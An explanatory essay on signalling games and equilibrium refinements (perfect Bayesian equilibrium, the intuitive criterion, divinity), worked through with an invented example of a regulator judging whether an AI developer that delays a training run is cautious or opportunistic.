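# Inferring an AI developer's hidden type from an unexpected action: signalling games and equilibrium refinements

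## Signalling games and why an unexpected action has no fixed meaning

A signalling game has two players, one of whom knows something the other would like to know. The informed player acts first. The other player sees the action, infers what it can about the hidden fact, and responds in a way that affects them both. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the earliest work to Michael Spence's model of education and Amotz Zahavi's model of signals among animals. In Spence's model, an employer can observe schooling but not ability. Able workers find schooling easier, so they get more of it, and the employer pays them more because of it. In Zahavi's model, a strong deer grows outsized antlers and shows its strength by surviving with them. Researchers gave such models a common mathematical form in the 1980s, and economists have since used it to study warranties, advertising and insurance. *Lecture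 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, adds the example of central banks, which may be tougher on inflation now than they would otherwise choose to be so that markets expect them to be tough later.

An AI regulator faces a similar problem. A company that trains large AI models knows its own priorities and its engineers' latest findings, but the regulator sees only what the company does. Suppose the company unexpectedly postpones a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) that it could have started on time. Either a careful company or one that merely wants to look careful might do this. The regulator has to judge which is more likely, but ordinary probability theory gives no answer when the delay was a complete surprise.

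### A developer delays a training run

The informed player is the sender, and the other player is the observer, which most of the literature calls the "receiver". The sender's type is whatever the sender knows or wants that determines what it stands to gain or lose and that the observer cannot see. Before the sender acts, the observer has a prior, which assigns a probability to each type. After seeing the action, the observer forms a belief, which again assigns a probability to each type, and picks a response. Each player then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. The payoff may depend on the type, the action and the response.

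The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has scheduled a training run, and a regulator will decide how closely to oversee it.

1. Chance settles the developer's type. It is cautious with probability 0.3 and an opportunist with probability 0.7. The developer knows which it is; the observer knows only the two probabilities.
2. The developer keeps to schedule or delays the run.
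3. The observer sees which of the two happened and either trusts the developer, which means light oversight, or inspects it.

Either type of developer gets 4 if it is trusted and 0 if it is inspected. A delay lowers the cautious type's payoff by 1 and the opportunist's by 2, perhaps because the cautious developer would spend part of the extra time on safety work it wanted to do anyway, while the opportunist would only fall behind its rivals. The observer gains 1 by trusting a cautious developer, loses 1 by trusting an opportunist, and gets 0 if it inspects. Each cell below lists the developer's payoff first and the observer's second.

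| Type and action | Observer trusts | Observer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, keeps to schedule | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Cautious, delays | 3, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Opportunist, keeps to schedule | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Opportunist, delays | 2, −1 | −2, 0 |

The observer's payoff depends only on the developer's type and the observer's own response, so a delay matters to the observer only as evidence about the type. A real regulator might welcome the extra months for their own sake, but leaving that benefit out of the model isolates the question of inference.

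The observer believes with probability μ that the developer is cautious. Trusting then has an expected payoff of μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1, and inspecting has a payoff of 0. The observer therefore trusts if μ is above one half, inspects if it is below, and is indifferent at exactly one half. At the prior of 0.3, trusting has an expected payoff of −0.4, so an observer that learns nothing from the developer's action inspects.

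All of these numbers are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. This is a strong assumption, and much of what can go wrong with the method results from it.

### An equilibrium that depends on a belief about something that never happens

Game theorists predict play by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a strategy for each player, together with beliefs for the observer, such that no player could do better by switching strategy. Wolitzky defines it for signalling games by three conditions. Each type of sender chooses the action that is best for it, given how the observer responds. After any action that some type takes, the observer updates its prior by Bayes' rule and chooses its best response given the updated belief. After an off-path action, which no type takes in equilibrium, the observer's response must still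 be the best one for some belief.

In one candidate equilibrium, both types keep to schedule, and the observer inspects a developer that keeps to schedule and would also inspect one that delayed.

The developer has no reason to depart from this. If it is inspected whatever it does, it gets 0 by keeping to schedule, while a delay gives the cautious type −1 and the opportunist −2. The observer also has no reason to change how it treats punctual developers. Both types are punctual, so punctuality doesn't help to tell them apart, the observer's belief stays at 0.3, and inspection is its better response.

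That leaves the response to a delay. Bayes' rule divides the probability that a cautious developer delays by the probability that any developer delays:

p(cautious | delay) = (0.3 × 0) / (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0) = 0/0

This expression is undefined, so the rule gives neither the prior nor one half. The definition of equilibrium lets the analyst choose any belief, provided that the observer's response is optimal given that belief. If the observer believes after a delay that the developer is cautious with probability 0.1, or any other probability below one half, its best response is to inspect, and the candidate is an equilibrium. If the probability is 0.8, the observer would trust a developer that delays. The cautious type would then get 3 by delaying and the opportunist would get 2, instead of the 0 that each gets in the candidate. Both would delay, so the candidate is not an equilibrium.

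Whether this equilibrium exists therefore depends on a number that no observation has determined, and play within the equilibrium will not determine it later. The observer would inspect after a delay, so no developer delays, and the observer never meets a case that could prove its belief wrong. Sobel describes a general way to construct such an equilibrium in the labour market. Every worker chooses the same level of schooling, and the employer treats any other choice as the mark of the least able worker. The equilibrium holds as long as even the least able worker prefers the common level to the least demanding alternative.

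The only limit on this freedom is that the response must be the best one for some belief. Suppose the observer could also close the developer down, which would lower the observer's own payoff by 10 whatever the developer's type. Threatening to do this after a delay would deter every type from delaying, but no belief about the developer would make it worth carrying out, so the definition excludes it. The definition allows the threat to inspect because inspecting is the observer's best response under some beliefs.

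### Pooling, separating and semi-separating equilibria

In a pooling equilibrium, such as the one above, all types act alike, so the observer learns nothing about the type from seeing the expected action. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the action reveals the type. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some type chooses at random between actions, so the action reveals the type only in part.

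With the payoffs in the table, no separating equilibrium exists. If only the cautious type delayed, the observer would trust every developer that delayed, and the opportunist would gain 2 by delaying too. If only the opportunist delayed, it would give up 2 in payoff and expose itself to inspection.

There is a semi-separating equilibrium, though. Let the observer answer a delay with trust half of the time, at random, and let it inspect every punctual developer. The opportunist expects 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 from delaying, the same as from keeping to schedule, so it is content to do either. The cautious type expects 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 and always delays. For the observer to be willing to choose at random, its belief after a delay has to be exactly one half, and that happens if the opportunist delays with probability 3/7:

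p(cautious | delay) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2

In this equilibrium six developers in ten delay, so Bayes' rule applies, and a delay raises the probability that the developer is cautious from 0.3 to 0.5. The expectations differ from before, but the players, payoffs and prior are the same.

Small changes to the numbers give a delay other meanings. If a delay reduced the opportunist's payoff by 5, copying the cautious type would leave it with −1 even if the observer fully trusted it. A separating equilibrium would then exist, in which a delay proves that the developer is cautious. If the original payoffs stay and the prior for the cautious type rises to 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which both types delay and the observer trusts them. Both accept the loss from delaying because the observer would take a punctual developer for an opportunist. In this equilibrium a delay leaves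 the observer's belief at 0.6, and keeping to schedule is the off-path action.

So a delay can be proof of caution, weak evidence of it, or no evidence at all, and in the first equilibrium its meaning is undefined. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies a similar idea to AI, drawing on evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through populations. In that paper, treating something as a signal means asking what meaning emerges from a community's use of it, beyond what it literally denotes. The company's press release may describe the delay as prudence, but the regulator's conclusion should depend on which companies issue such press releases, and when.

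Cost can make types act differently. A costly signal here means an action that costs some types more than others, while cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing and that nobody can verify. If the developer in the example could only announce that it was cautious, the opportunist would make the same announcement, since it values trust just as much, and the observer would keep its prior. Sobel states the general result that, when all types rank the observer's responses in the same order, free messages cannot lead the observer to respond in different ways, leaving aside cases of indifference.

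A difference in how much each type would lose by delaying does not by itself determine what a delay means. In the earlier example where the developer loses 5 by delaying, an opportunist would be worse off delaying whatever the observer did next. The pooling equilibrium in the earlier table still exists, however, if the observer would attribute any delay to an opportunist. That belief looks perverse, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits it. The problem grows when the sender has more actions to choose from. If the developer could delay by any length of time, there would typically be a continuum of pooling equilibria and another of separating ones, as Sobel shows for signals that vary along a scale. Game theorists have therefore devised refinements, which restrict what the observer may believe after an off-path action; *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) compares several of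 them.

### What the analyst has to settle first

The example specified the game in advance. A regulator facing a real delay has to work out the game for itself, and if it gets the game wrong, a refinement will give a precise answer about a different situation.

A signalling model has to begin by specifying the sender. The usual choice is "the company", but a company's decision may come from a chief executive, from a board that overruled the chief executive, or from a bargain between departments that none of them would have chosen alone. Each of these senders would have different things to lose. A delay that loses shareholders money may do little harm to a research director who wanted more time. If the research director made the decision but the regulator models the shareholders' losses, the regulator will overestimate what the delay proves.

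Existing signalling models differ in who the sender is. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the sender is a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI, and the receiver is a rival state. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reverse the usual roles by making a human the sender and an AI system the receiver. The human sends information about her preferences, and the AI decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* covers two separate claims, that an AI system poses no significant danger to third parties and that the organisation developing or deploying it poses none. When an AI model under test declines a dangerous request, the refusal may be evidence about the model. But if its developer trained it to refuse that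 very request, the refusal is better treated as the developer's action, and the relevant cost is the developer's cost of training it to refuse.

Several senders can also act at once. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that signals about AI can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that sending more than one signal can have complementary or contradictory effects. For example, a developer may delay a training run in the same week as its government announces a national race for better models. An observer who treats the two as one sender will find that no single set of payoffs explains both actions.

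A type can be a preference or a piece of information. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the state's type, restrained or aggressive, is a preference about whether to use its advantage to override the other state's sovereignty. The worker in Spence's model has private information about her ability. In the off-switch model of Benavoli and colleagues, a type combines the human's tastes with the random errors she makes in expressing them.

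This difference affects how a regulator should respond to a delayed training run. In the running example, the types differ in how much they lose by delaying, and a regulator that becomes confident that the developer is cautious relaxes. Suppose instead that the developer's private knowledge is a test result, and that it delays when an earlier model has shown an alarming ability. The delay is then a reason to send inspectors at once, even if the developer's motives are honourable. A regulator whose model includes only the cautious and opportunist types would treat the same delay as a reason not to inspect. To cover both possibilities, it needs at least four types, one for each combination of motive and test result, and a prior for each.

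Omitting a type is probably the easiest mistake to make here and the hardest to notice afterwards. Computer scientists have met this problem when building software agents that predict other agents, because their methods also start from a list of possible types and a prior. As the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains, beliefs can often point to the true type after a few observations if that type, or one sufficiently like it, is on the list. If the list has no such type, more data will not help, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) shows that when an agent does not know the set of types, wrong hypotheses can still preserve a certain form of optimality in completing a task, under a condition that a user can check. This result is more useful to an agent with a task to complete than to a regulator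 trying to identify the type itself.

The running example shows how much can hang on one omission. Add a developer whose chip supplier has failed to deliver, so that it delays no matter how the observer will respond. Sobel's glossary has a term for such a player, a behavioural type, which is constrained to follow a given strategy. Give it a prior of 0.02 and shrink the other two to 0.294 and 0.686, which preserves their old odds of 3 to 7. (People seem to revise in roughly this way. In an experiment on unforeseen events, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found no systematic departure from the rule of preserving old odds when the new situation contained elements of the old one.)

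A delay now has positive probability. If the cautious type and the opportunist both keep to schedule, the observer uses Bayes' rule to attribute every delay to the developer without chips. If trusting that developer gives the observer a payoff of −1, as with an opportunist, the observer inspects, and the original outcome survives with a belief that is derived rather than assumed. If trusting it gives a payoff of 1, the observer trusts everyone who delays, so the other two types also want to delay, and the equilibrium in which they keep to schedule no longer exists. This is true even if the prior probability of a developer without chips is one in a million.

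Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg (1988) address this kind of fragility in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*. An analyst who rejects an equilibrium because of what he "knows" about the game may have second thoughts if he could not reject it in games arbitrarily close to the one he wrote down. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, add that when a player does what the model said it would not do, one plausible inference is that its payoffs were never what the model assumed. Refinements usually exclude that inference. They continue to restrict beliefs using a hypothesis about play that the surprising action has just contradicted, which Dekel and Fudenberg regard as an internal inconsistency. The objection seems right only up to a point, since an observer that rewrites the payoffs after each surprise can explain anything. A regulator should therefore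 list a wide range of possible types before any surprise occurs, including mundane ones such as a developer with a late delivery.

The analyst must then list the responses that the observer can actually give. A sender chooses an action by considering the responses it might bring, and the definition of equilibrium allows only responses that are best for the observer under some belief. In the example, a developer can benefit from a delay because the regulator might respond with trust. If the law requires the regulator to inspect every developer above a certain size, neither type of large developer could have delayed in the hope of lighter oversight, so the delay must have another explanation. The analyst can also make the opposite mistake of listing a power that the regulator has in law but cannot fully use. An inspectorate without enough staff to inspect everyone will leave some developers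 alone whatever it believes about them, and developers will know that.

Other audiences also respond to the delay. Investors may sell, customers may sign contracts with a firm that looks dependable, and rivals may speed up. If the delay wins the developer a large government contract, the figure of 4 for regulatory trust leaves out most of the developer's motive, and the delay may have had nothing to do with the regulator.

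An action is off-path only relative to a particular equilibrium. The delay in the example never happens in the pooling equilibrium but happens six times in ten in the semi-separating one, though the game is the same. An analyst therefore has to say which equilibrium the players were in and give evidence for it, such as the developer's earlier runs, its published commitments or its competitors' habits. The risk is that the developer and the regulator had different equilibria in mind. The developer may have come from a market where delays earn trust about half the time, while the regulator comes from one where nobody delays. In that case the delay was ordinary behaviour for the developer, and there is no hidden message in it for the regulator to find.

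Dekel and Fudenberg suggest that a surprised player might first ask whether it was wrong about how the other side would play, and question its beliefs about the other side's payoffs only if that fails to explain what happened. A regulator would therefore check its understanding of normal practice before concluding that the developer is a different sort of company than it had assumed.

Finally, the action may have been rare but not unexpected in the theory's sense. Bayes' rule gives 0/0 only when the probability of a delay is exactly zero. Suppose past records show that 5 per cent of cautious developers and 1 per cent of opportunists delay a run for ordinary reasons. After a delay, the probability that the developer is cautious is then 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.007), or about 0.68, and no refinement is needed. A regulator that treats such a delay as a zero-probability event ignores these records,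 which are its only hard evidence. If the observer starts to trust developers on this basis, however, opportunists gain a reason to delay more often, and the records go out of date. Wolitzky mentions a family of models that removes off-path actions altogether by assuming that the observer sees every action with some noise.

An observer may also abandon its prior after an event that the prior made unlikely but not impossible. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes an observer that assigns probabilities to several candidate priors and uses the most probable one until something happens to which that prior gave a probability at or below a set threshold. The observer then updates the probabilities of all the candidates and adopts the most probable. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and the regulator gives probability 0.9 to a prior under which 1 per cent of runs are delayed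 and 0.1 to one under which 20 per cent are. A delay has a probability of only 1 per cent under the first prior, so the regulator reconsiders. Multiplying each prior's probability by the probability it gives a delay yields 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the first and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the second, so the regulator switches to the second prior and uses it to interpret the delay.

Ortoleva offers this partly to describe how people tend to overreact to news they thought improbable, and partly to cover events of probability zero, for which Bayes' rule is undefined. Sun (2019), in *Hypothesis testing equilibrium in signalling games*, applies the idea to senders and observers. If the observer rethinks its prior only after messages of probability zero, the resulting equilibria are a subset of the standard ones, so the procedure acts as a refinement. If it also does so after messages that were only improbable,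 play can differ from any standard equilibrium. The probability below which the regulator rethinks its prior then becomes part of the game, and a developer deciding whether to delay would need to know it.

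## Ruling out senders who could not gain: the intuitive criterion

In the running example, both types of developer can keep to schedule because Bayes' rule is undefined after a delay, so the observer may attribute the delay to either type. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps limited this freedom in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under their intuitive criterion, the observer gives no weight to a type that would have lost by the action however favourably the observer responded, provided that some other type could have gained. Kreps and Sobel, in *Signalling* (1994), trace the idea to a 1981 article by Sanford Grossman, who used it informally before Cho and Kreps defined it formally.

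### The procedure

An analyst applies the test to one equilibrium and one off-path action at a time.

1. Fix the equilibrium and write down the payoff that each type gets in it.
2. List the observer's reasonable responses to the off-path action, meaning those that would be best for the observer under some belief about the type. For each type, find the highest payoff that the action could bring under any of these responses.
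3. Delete every type whose highest payoff falls short of its equilibrium payoff. Economists call the action "equilibrium dominated" for such a type.
4. Assume that the observer gives the deleted types no weight, and list the responses that could still be best. If some remaining type would get more than its equilibrium payoff under every one of them, that type would take the action, and the equilibrium fails.

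In symbols, let u\*(t) be the equilibrium payoff of type t, and u(t, s, a) its payoff if it takes action s and the observer responds with a. Let T be the set of all types, and let R(s, T) contain every response to s that is best under some belief about the types in T. The deleted types are

B(s) = { t : u(t, s, a) < u\*(t) for every a in R(s, T) }

and the equilibrium fails if, for some action s, a type t outside B(s) has

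u(t, s, a) > u\*(t) for every a in R(s, T without B(s)).

The deletion step uses the best case for each type and the final step uses the worst, as explained in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. A type stays on the list if it could gain under the most favourable reasonable response, but it upsets the equilibrium only if it would gain under the least favourable response that is left. According to *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, most confusion concerns the best case. An easy mistake is to calculate it from the response that the equilibrium prescribes. No type can gain under that response, or the candidate would not be an equilibrium.

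A type stays on the list if its best payoff from the unexpected action equals its equilibrium payoff. If the test deletes every type, no type remains that could gain from the action, so the equilibrium passes and the observer may hold any belief about the sender's type. An observer who sees such an action should suspect that the list of types or the payoffs are wrong.

### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps illustrated the criterion with a game in which a sender chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The numbers here appear in *Cho and Kreps* (2013), a blog summary of their article. The sender is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9. Weak senders prefer quiche and strong ones prefer beer. The observer sees the breakfast and decides whether to challenge the sender to a duel. For either type, having the preferred breakfast is worth 1 and avoiding the duel is worth 2. The observer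 gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first.

| Type and breakfast | No duel | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, quiche | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Weak, beer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Strong, beer | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

In one pooling equilibrium both types eat quiche. The observer does not fight quiche eaters, since nine in ten are strong, but would fight anyone who drank beer. Strong senders put up with quiche to avoid a fight. Fighting a beer drinker is a best response if the observer believes the drinker is weak with probability at least one half. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief even though beer is the strong type's favourite.

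The weak type gets 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, so step 3 deletes the weak type. The strong type gets 2 and could get 3 from beer, so it stays. An observer who is sure that a beer drinker is strong will not fight. The strong type would therefore get 3 from beer, so the equilibrium fails.

Cho and Kreps motivated the reasoning with a speech that the sender might make while drinking beer, which could go like this: "I am having beer. If I were weak, I would have been eating quiche in peace, and nothing you could do now would leave me better off than that. So you should conclude that I am strong, and if you do, you can see why I chose beer." The sender doesn't have to say this aloud, because the observer can work it out from the payoffs. The speech would not be evidence of strength without the choice of beer, because a weak sender could say the same words while eating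 quiche.

The other pooling equilibrium survives the test. In it, both types drink beer, and the observer would fight anyone who ate quiche. The weak type gets 2 and the strong type gets 3. The strong type could get at most 2 from quiche, so the test rules out the strong type as the sender, and the observer must conclude that a quiche eater is weak. The observer would then fight, so the weak type would get only 1 from quiche and has no reason to switch.

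The test rules out weak senders as beer drinkers in one equilibrium, even though they choose beer in the other. Beer is a bad choice for a weak sender only if that sender was already getting quiche without a duel. An overseer who wants to rule out a type this way has to know what payoff that type was getting before the unexpected action, as well as how much the action itself lowered its payoff.

### Grounds for accepting the test

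Wolitzky notes that beliefs after expected actions satisfy the same restriction automatically. In any perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a type does not take an action if it would do better with another action no matter how the receiver responds, so Bayes' rule gives that type probability zero when the action is observed. The intuitive criterion extends this restriction to unexpected actions.

Kreps and Sobel cite a more formal justification. In games with finitely many types, actions and responses, and leaving aside coincidental payoffs, if an equilibrium fails the criterion, its outcome is not strategically stable. Roughly speaking, an outcome is strategically stable only if it survives every way of adding small mistakes to the players' strategies.

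A third argument comes from learning. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) models large populations of senders and observers who meet at random, know each other's payoffs and learn from experience how the other side behaves. Inexperienced senders experiment with unusual actions, so these actions are rare but do occur. Senders also learn what the usual action brings, and a type that could not do better with the unusual action has little reason to keep trying it. Observers who have watched this for long enough come to associate the unusual action with the types that could gain. Under certain conditions, every outcome that lasts among patient, long-lived players passes the intuitive criterion. The argument suits markets in which thousands of people play the same game. A regulator that oversees a handful of AI companies has no comparable experience and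 has to rely on the payoffs it attributes to them.

Another argument about the beer-quiche game doesn't rely on a speech. Wolitzky describes work by Tommaso Denti in which looking at the sender's breakfast slightly lowers the observer's payoff. If nobody ever drank beer, the observer would do better not to look, and so could not act on a threat to fight beer drinkers. In every equilibrium of that game the strong type drinks beer, and as the loss from looking shrinks towards zero, the weak type almost always does too. This approach agrees with the intuitive criterion here, but the two can differ in other games.

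The criterion's weak point is that it treats the equilibrium payoffs as something the players already have and would give up only for something better. Kreps and Sobel report the obvious complaint that if the equilibrium is in doubt, so are its payoffs. The objection that the criterion proves too much comes from this complaint. Cho and Kreps themselves conceded that it was "not completely intuitive".

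### Spence's education model

The criterion's best-known effect is in Spence's model of education. In a version from *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, a low-ability worker produces 1 and a high-ability worker produces 2. Getting m units of schooling costs the low type m and the high type m/2, and doesn't raise either's output. Employers compete for workers, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

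In a separating equilibrium, the low type gets no schooling and a wage of 1, while the high type gets a wage of 2 and enough schooling to deter the low type from copying it. Any amount of schooling from 1 to 2 can be an equilibrium if employers assume that anyone with less is a low type. Suppose the high type gets 1.4 units of schooling, for a payoff of 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, and a worker then appears with 1.2 units. Even at the top wage, a low type with that much schooling would have a payoff of only 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, less than the 1 it gets with no schooling, so the test rules out the low type. Employers must then pay the worker 2. A high type would therefore get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by switching to 1.2 units, which is more than 1.3, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument removes every separating equilibrium in which the high type gets more than 1 unit. Below 1 unit, a low type could gain if it were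 paid the top wage, so the test doesn't rule it out and employers may still assume the worker is a low type.

Pooling also fails the test. If half the workers are of each type and none gets schooling, all earn 1.5. Schooling of 0.75 would leave a low type with at most 1.25, while a high type would get 1.625 if employers recognised it. The only equilibrium outcome that survives is the separating one with the least schooling. The proportion of low types doesn't affect this result, because the test rules out types without using the prior.

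The criterion is much weaker with three types. In another example from the same paper, 35 per cent of workers produce 1, 20 per cent produce 2 and 45 per cent produce 3, and schooling of m costs each type m divided by what it produces. In one equilibrium, the lower two types get no schooling and a wage of 1.36, their average product, while the top type separates with schooling of 3.27. The middle type would do better with schooling of 1 and a wage of 2, which would leave it with 1.5, and the lowest type could not profit by copying it at that wage. But the lowest type would gain if employers took it for the top type and paid 3, which would leave it with 2, so the criterion cannot rule it out. Employers may then attribute the schooling to the lowest type and pay 1. The middle type would need schooling above 1.64 to rule out the lowest type, but that would leave it with less than 1.18 at a wage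 of 2, the only wage it could count on. The equilibrium passes because the middle type already gets 1.36.

This matters for a regulator that follows the earlier advice to list several types. Each added type might be one that could have gained from the action under the response most favourable to it, in which case the regulator can't rule it out.

The intuitive criterion can remain strong even when there are more types. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies borrowers who know better than investors how much they would lose by defaulting. Suppose borrowers with much to lose and borrowers with little to lose offer the same interest rate, but only those with much to lose repay. A borrower then unexpectedly offers a slightly lower rate. An investor who was sure of repayment would lend almost as much as before, so a borrower who plans to repay could gain from the lower interest.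 A borrower who plans to default never pays the interest, so it would only lose from the smaller loan. The criterion therefore rules out defaulters as the source of the offer, and the equilibrium fails. Li shows that, for any number of types, each borrower in an equilibrium that passes the test does only as well as it would if investors knew it was the type with the least to lose.

### The delayed training run

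In the pooling equilibrium of the running example, the observer inspects everyone and both types get 0. After a delay, the observer could reasonably trust, inspect, or choose between the two at random. Trust would be best for both types, giving the cautious type 3 and the opportunist 2. Both payoffs exceed 0, so the test rules out neither type. The observer may therefore assign any probability to the developer being cautious after a delay, including the low probabilities that support the equilibrium, so the equilibrium passes the test.

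The opportunist loses twice as much by delaying as the cautious type does, but the criterion depends only on whether a type could gain. Trust is worth 4, so the criterion rules out neither an opportunist that loses 1.1 by delaying nor one that loses 3.9.

If the opportunist's loss from delaying rises to 5, it gets −1 even if the observer trusts it afterwards, so the test rules it out as the developer that delayed. The observer must then conclude that a developer that delays is cautious, and trusts it. The cautious type can therefore get 3 for certain by delaying, instead of 0, so pooling fails and only the separating equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium one type delays and the other does not, so neither action is unexpected and the criterion has nothing further to test.

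A theorist uses the final step to discard the equilibrium, but a regulator surprised by a real delay can stop after deleting the types that could not have gained from it. To delete the opportunist, the regulator needs good grounds for thinking that the opportunist's loss exceeds everything it could have hoped to gain, but not a precise figure for that loss. In the example, a government contract worth 2 to a trusted developer would raise the opportunist's best payoff from −1 to 1, so the regulator could no longer rule the opportunist out.

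The result also depends on what developers expect from keeping to schedule. If the losses are again 1 and 2 but the regulator has staff to inspect only four developers in ten, each developer expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 when all keep to schedule. A trusted delay would still give the opportunist 2, which is now less than it expects from keeping to schedule, while the cautious type would get 3 and so could gain. The test therefore rules out the opportunist, even though its loss from a delay is unchanged.

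Kreps and Sobel explain that no equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, where messages such as announcements do not directly affect payoffs, can fail the intuitive criterion. The observer can respond to an unexpected message exactly as it responds to an expected one, so any type that sends the expected message would do equally well by sending the unexpected one. The test therefore cannot rule out that type as the sender of the unexpected message.

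### No probabilities for the types that remain

Fudenberg and He state that the criterion places no restriction on the relative likelihood of two types when the action is equilibrium dominated for neither. It therefore does not make the surviving types equally likely or return them to their prior odds, though people often assume it does. Fudenberg and He also construct a game that shows how much freedom this leaves in the receiver's beliefs.

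In that game, the prior probability is 3/4 for type A and 1/4 for type B. Both types take the expected action, which gives A 4 and B 6. An unexpected action would give either type 7 if the observer responded favourably and 3 if it responded unfavourably, so A could gain up to 3 and B only up to 1. The observer wants to respond favourably to A and unfavourably to B, so the equilibrium holds only if the observer would assign B a probability of at least 1/2 after an unexpected action. That is at least double B's prior probability, even though B had less to gain. The equilibrium still passes the intuitive criterion because both types could gain.

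With the original losses in the running example, a regulator that can rule out neither type might assign each a probability of 50 per cent. At that belief it is indifferent between trusting and inspecting, so its decision would rest on a number it had made up. The prior of 0.3 would lead it to inspect, but the criterion does not supply that number either. It allows any belief, from certainty that the developer is cautious to certainty that it is an opportunist.

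## Comparing how readily each type would act: divinity and universal divinity

In the running example, the intuitive criterion lets the observer believe anything after the delay. But the cautious developer loses 1 by delaying, so a modest chance of trust is enough to tempt it, while the opportunist loses 2 and needs a better chance. In *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, Banks and Sobel (1987) based two tests, divinity and universal divinity, on this kind of comparison. Both move the observer's belief towards the type that would act more readily.

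### Response thresholds

Suppose that after a delay the observer trusts the developer with probability q and otherwise inspects. In the pooling equilibrium, each type gets 0 by keeping to schedule. The cautious type expects 4q − 1 from a delay, which is more than 0 if q is above 1/4. The opportunist expects 4q − 2, so it would delay only if q were above 1/2. These cutoffs are the types' response thresholds, and each equals the type's loss from delaying divided by the value of trust to that type.

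A single number is not enough when the observer has more than two responses, so the general definitions use sets. Take an off-path action s and every reasonable response a, random ones included. For each type t, let

D(t) = { a : u(t, s, a) > u\*(t) }

D⁰(t) = { a : u(t, s, a) = u\*(t) }

where u\*(t) is again the type's equilibrium payoff. Type t would gain from the action under the responses in D(t) and break even under those in D⁰(t). In the example, the opportunist's set D contains every q above 1/2 and the cautious type's contains every q above 1/4, so any chance of trust that would tempt the opportunist would also tempt the cautious type. The intuitive criterion depends only on whether a type's two sets are empty. Banks and Sobel's tests also depend on whether one type's set contains another's.

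### A low offer before a trial

Banks and Sobel introduced the idea with the example of a lawsuit. The defendant knows whether it was negligent, but the plaintiff does not. The defendant offers a settlement of 3 or 5, and the plaintiff either accepts or goes to trial. A trial costs the defendant 6, and the court always makes a negligent defendant pay the plaintiff another 5. Each cell gives the defendant's payoff first.

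| Defendant and offer | Plaintiff accepts | Plaintiff rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Not negligent, offers 3 | −3, 3 | −6, 0 |
| Negligent, offers 3 | −3, 3 | −11, 5 |
| Not negligent, offers 5 | −5, 5 | −6, 0 |
| Negligent, offers 5 | −5, 5 | −11, 5 |

The prior probability that the defendant is negligent is 1/2. In one equilibrium, both types offer 5, and the plaintiff accepts 5 but would reject 3. Rejecting 3 makes sense only if the plaintiff expects at least 3 from a trial, so an offer of 3 must raise the plaintiff's belief that the defendant is negligent from 1/2 to at least 3/5.

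If the plaintiff accepts an offer of 3 with probability a, a defendant who was not negligent expects −6 + 3a, which is better than the equilibrium payoff of −5 when a exceeds 1/3. A negligent defendant would lose more at trial, so it expects −11 + 8a and does better than −5 only when a exceeds 3/4. The defendant who was not negligent would make the low offer whenever the negligent one would, and also when a is between 1/3 and 3/4, so Banks and Sobel found it implausible that the offer should count as evidence of negligence.

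Under divinity, the probability of negligence can't rise above its prior of one half. A trial is then worth at most 2.5 to the plaintiff, who should accept 3. Both types of defendant would therefore switch to the low offer, so the equilibrium fails. The intuitive criterion has no effect here because either type would rather pay 3 than 5. In another equilibrium, both types offer 3 and the plaintiff accepts. This equilibrium passes every test because neither type could do better.

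This argument depends on the prior. If four in five defendants were negligent, divinity would allow the plaintiff to keep that same estimate after seeing a low offer and therefore reject the offer, which would sustain the equilibrium with the high offers.

### How divinity limits the observer's belief

Sobel states divinity as a rule about odds. If the responses that leave type t at least as well off are only some of those that do the same for type t′, then

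p(t′ | s) / p(t | s) ≥ p(t′) / p(t)

The unexpected action may raise the odds in favour of the readier type or leave them alone, but may not lower them.

The rule comes from Banks and Sobel's original definition. They suppose that every type of sender expects the same response. Types that would gain under that response take the action, types that would lose do not, and types that would break even may take it with any frequency. Bayes' rule then gives a belief. Repeating this for every possible response gives all the beliefs the observer may hold. For the delayed training run, with a prior of 0.3 for the cautious type, the results are as follows.

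| Chance of trust that the developer expects | Who delays | Belief that the developer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Neither type | None |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | Only the cautious type | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | The cautious type, and the opportunist with any frequency | From 0.3 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Both types | 0.3 |

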